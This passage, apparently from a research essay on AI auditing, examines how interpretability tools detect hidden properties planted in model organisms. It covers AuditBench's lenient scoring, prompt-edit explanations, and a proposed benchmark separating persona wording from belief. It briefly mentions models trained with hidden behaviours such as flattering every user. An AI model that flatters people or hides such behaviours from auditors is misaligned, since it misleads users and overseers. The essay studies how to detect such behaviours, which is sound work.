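An oracle's success also depends on how the researchers planted the property. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator using oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it only from the outputs of another model with the quirk. The rate fell to 5.6% when that other model had learned from pairs of better and worse replies.

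Anderson argued that different representations can produce the same behaviour. These models show that even when two models match on a behaviour, it can be easier to find in one model's hidden states than in the other's. They don't prove that the representations differ, since a tool can miss a representation that is there. The behaviour may be easier to find in directly trained models partly because their training text was unnatural and left a recognisable trace. Cywiński and colleagues had a similar problem in an early draft, where white-box tools did unrealistically well until the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training. Szablewski and colleagues found that such mixing doesn't reliably solve the problem.

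Their best results mostly came from comparing a model with the version it was trained from. Auditors of a finished commercial model often have nothing similar to compare it with. Investigators studying personas in an open-weight surrogate always have a comparison, because they can run the same weights without the persona prompt.

### Explanations that predict the effect of an edit

Planted properties have a further drawback as a guide to personas, because a persona is already in the prompt. Investigators can look for a secret word by checking the hidden states for anything the prompt doesn't mention. But if a model is playing a physician and an oracle reading its hidden states outputs something medical, investigators learn nothing new.

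*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, when asked about a function that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The function's two parameters were called "max" and "min" but did not act as a maximum and minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. Their automated system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviours like this one and tests 5 to 15 edits of the prompt to explain each one, at a cost of one or two dollars.

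The researchers then used the edits to test interpretability tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversation and a proposed edit, and had it predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. On some trials the model could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

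The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The third tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor couldn't alter the prompt or the hidden states, so the result doesn't apply to steering or activation patching. This result is probably a better guide for a persona study than the successes with secret words, because the cause in a persona study is also in the prompt.

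Editing prompts needs only ordinary access, so outsiders can use the same approach on a closed model. The control conditions in the physician study, such as another profession or a list without clinical words, are edits of this kind, and the investigators could predict each result before running the test. Wrong explanations will fail such tests. Even a correct explanation describes only how inputs affect answers, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues state that their explanations are not about the model's internal computation.

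### What a success counts for

By AuditBench's standard, an investigator who notices that a model flatters everyone has found the behaviour. This finding doesn't show how the model represents flattery, or whether it represents its own tendency to flatter at all.

Allowing ten guesses is also lenient. If each guess had a 3% chance of matching the hidden behaviour by luck, at least one of ten independent guesses would match 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The real chance depends on how broad the guesses are and how generous the judge is, and could be measured by having an investigator guess without talking to the model. Nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right, whereas a published claim about a persona is a single guess. The investigator in AuditBench also knew that there was a hidden behaviour to find.

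### A planted test for persona effects

The same kind of test could show whether investigators can tell a change of wording from a change of belief. It would need models for which it is already known whether a persona prompt changes their wording or their beliefs. Nobody seems to have built such a set, but most of the parts exist.

The researchers could start by inventing an operation, so that no model has prior knowledge of it, and training every model on documents which state that 4% of patients have complications. Further training would then give each model one of three responses to the prompt "You are an experienced physician". The table shows the intended results with that prompt in place.

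| Model | Stated rate | Stated rate when asked to leave the role aside | Rate that a truth probe reads as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Adverse events in 4%" | 4% | 4% |
| Role-play | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Belief | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Training may not produce what the researchers intend, especially in the last column, since the depth of a trained belief varies with the training method. They would therefore have to check every model with more than one probe and discard any that fail before an investigator sees them. They should also use several training methods for each row, because an investigator could otherwise learn to recognise the method instead of the effect.

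Accidental side effects of training could also reveal a model's hidden property. Because of an error in the training data, many of AuditBench's KTO models originally added invented user messages to their replies. Sheshadri and colleagues found such messages in about a fifth of the transcripts they scanned, and had to retrain the models and repeat their experiments.

One group of investigators would get only text, through an interface as restricted as GPT-6 Astra's. A second group would also get log probabilities, and a third would also get hidden states. Each group would give a single verdict per model. The set of models should include unmodified ones, to measure how often investigators report an effect that isn't there.

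The simplest comparison is between the wording model and the belief model, which should be easy to tell apart from text alone. When asked how many of 200 patients will have complications, the wording model should answer 8 and the belief model 24, whatever vocabulary they use. If a coin toss decides the type of each of 24 models, an investigator with no information would get 17 or more right only about 3% of the time.

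Telling role-play from belief is harder. In the table, asking the model to drop the role distinguishes the two, but researchers could train a role-play model that never drops it. If its answers matched the belief model's on every question, investigators could tell the two apart only by their hidden states. In practice the match would be imperfect, and the test would show whether investigators can find the remaining differences.

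A similar set of models could test claims about geometry. The researchers would train some models to represent an invented word as closer to "danger" under the persona, and others only to pick "danger" more often when offered a list. They would confirm the difference by measuring the cosines between hidden states.

If a method fails on these models, that would be a strong reason to distrust it on a closed one. Passing would be weaker evidence that it works there, because an ordinary persona prompt changes a model's answers without any training, and its effects may be subtler than those deliberately trained into a model. Investigators who pass could then test the method on ordinary persona prompts in open-weight models, reach their verdicts from text alone, and have other researchers compare those verdicts with the hidden states.
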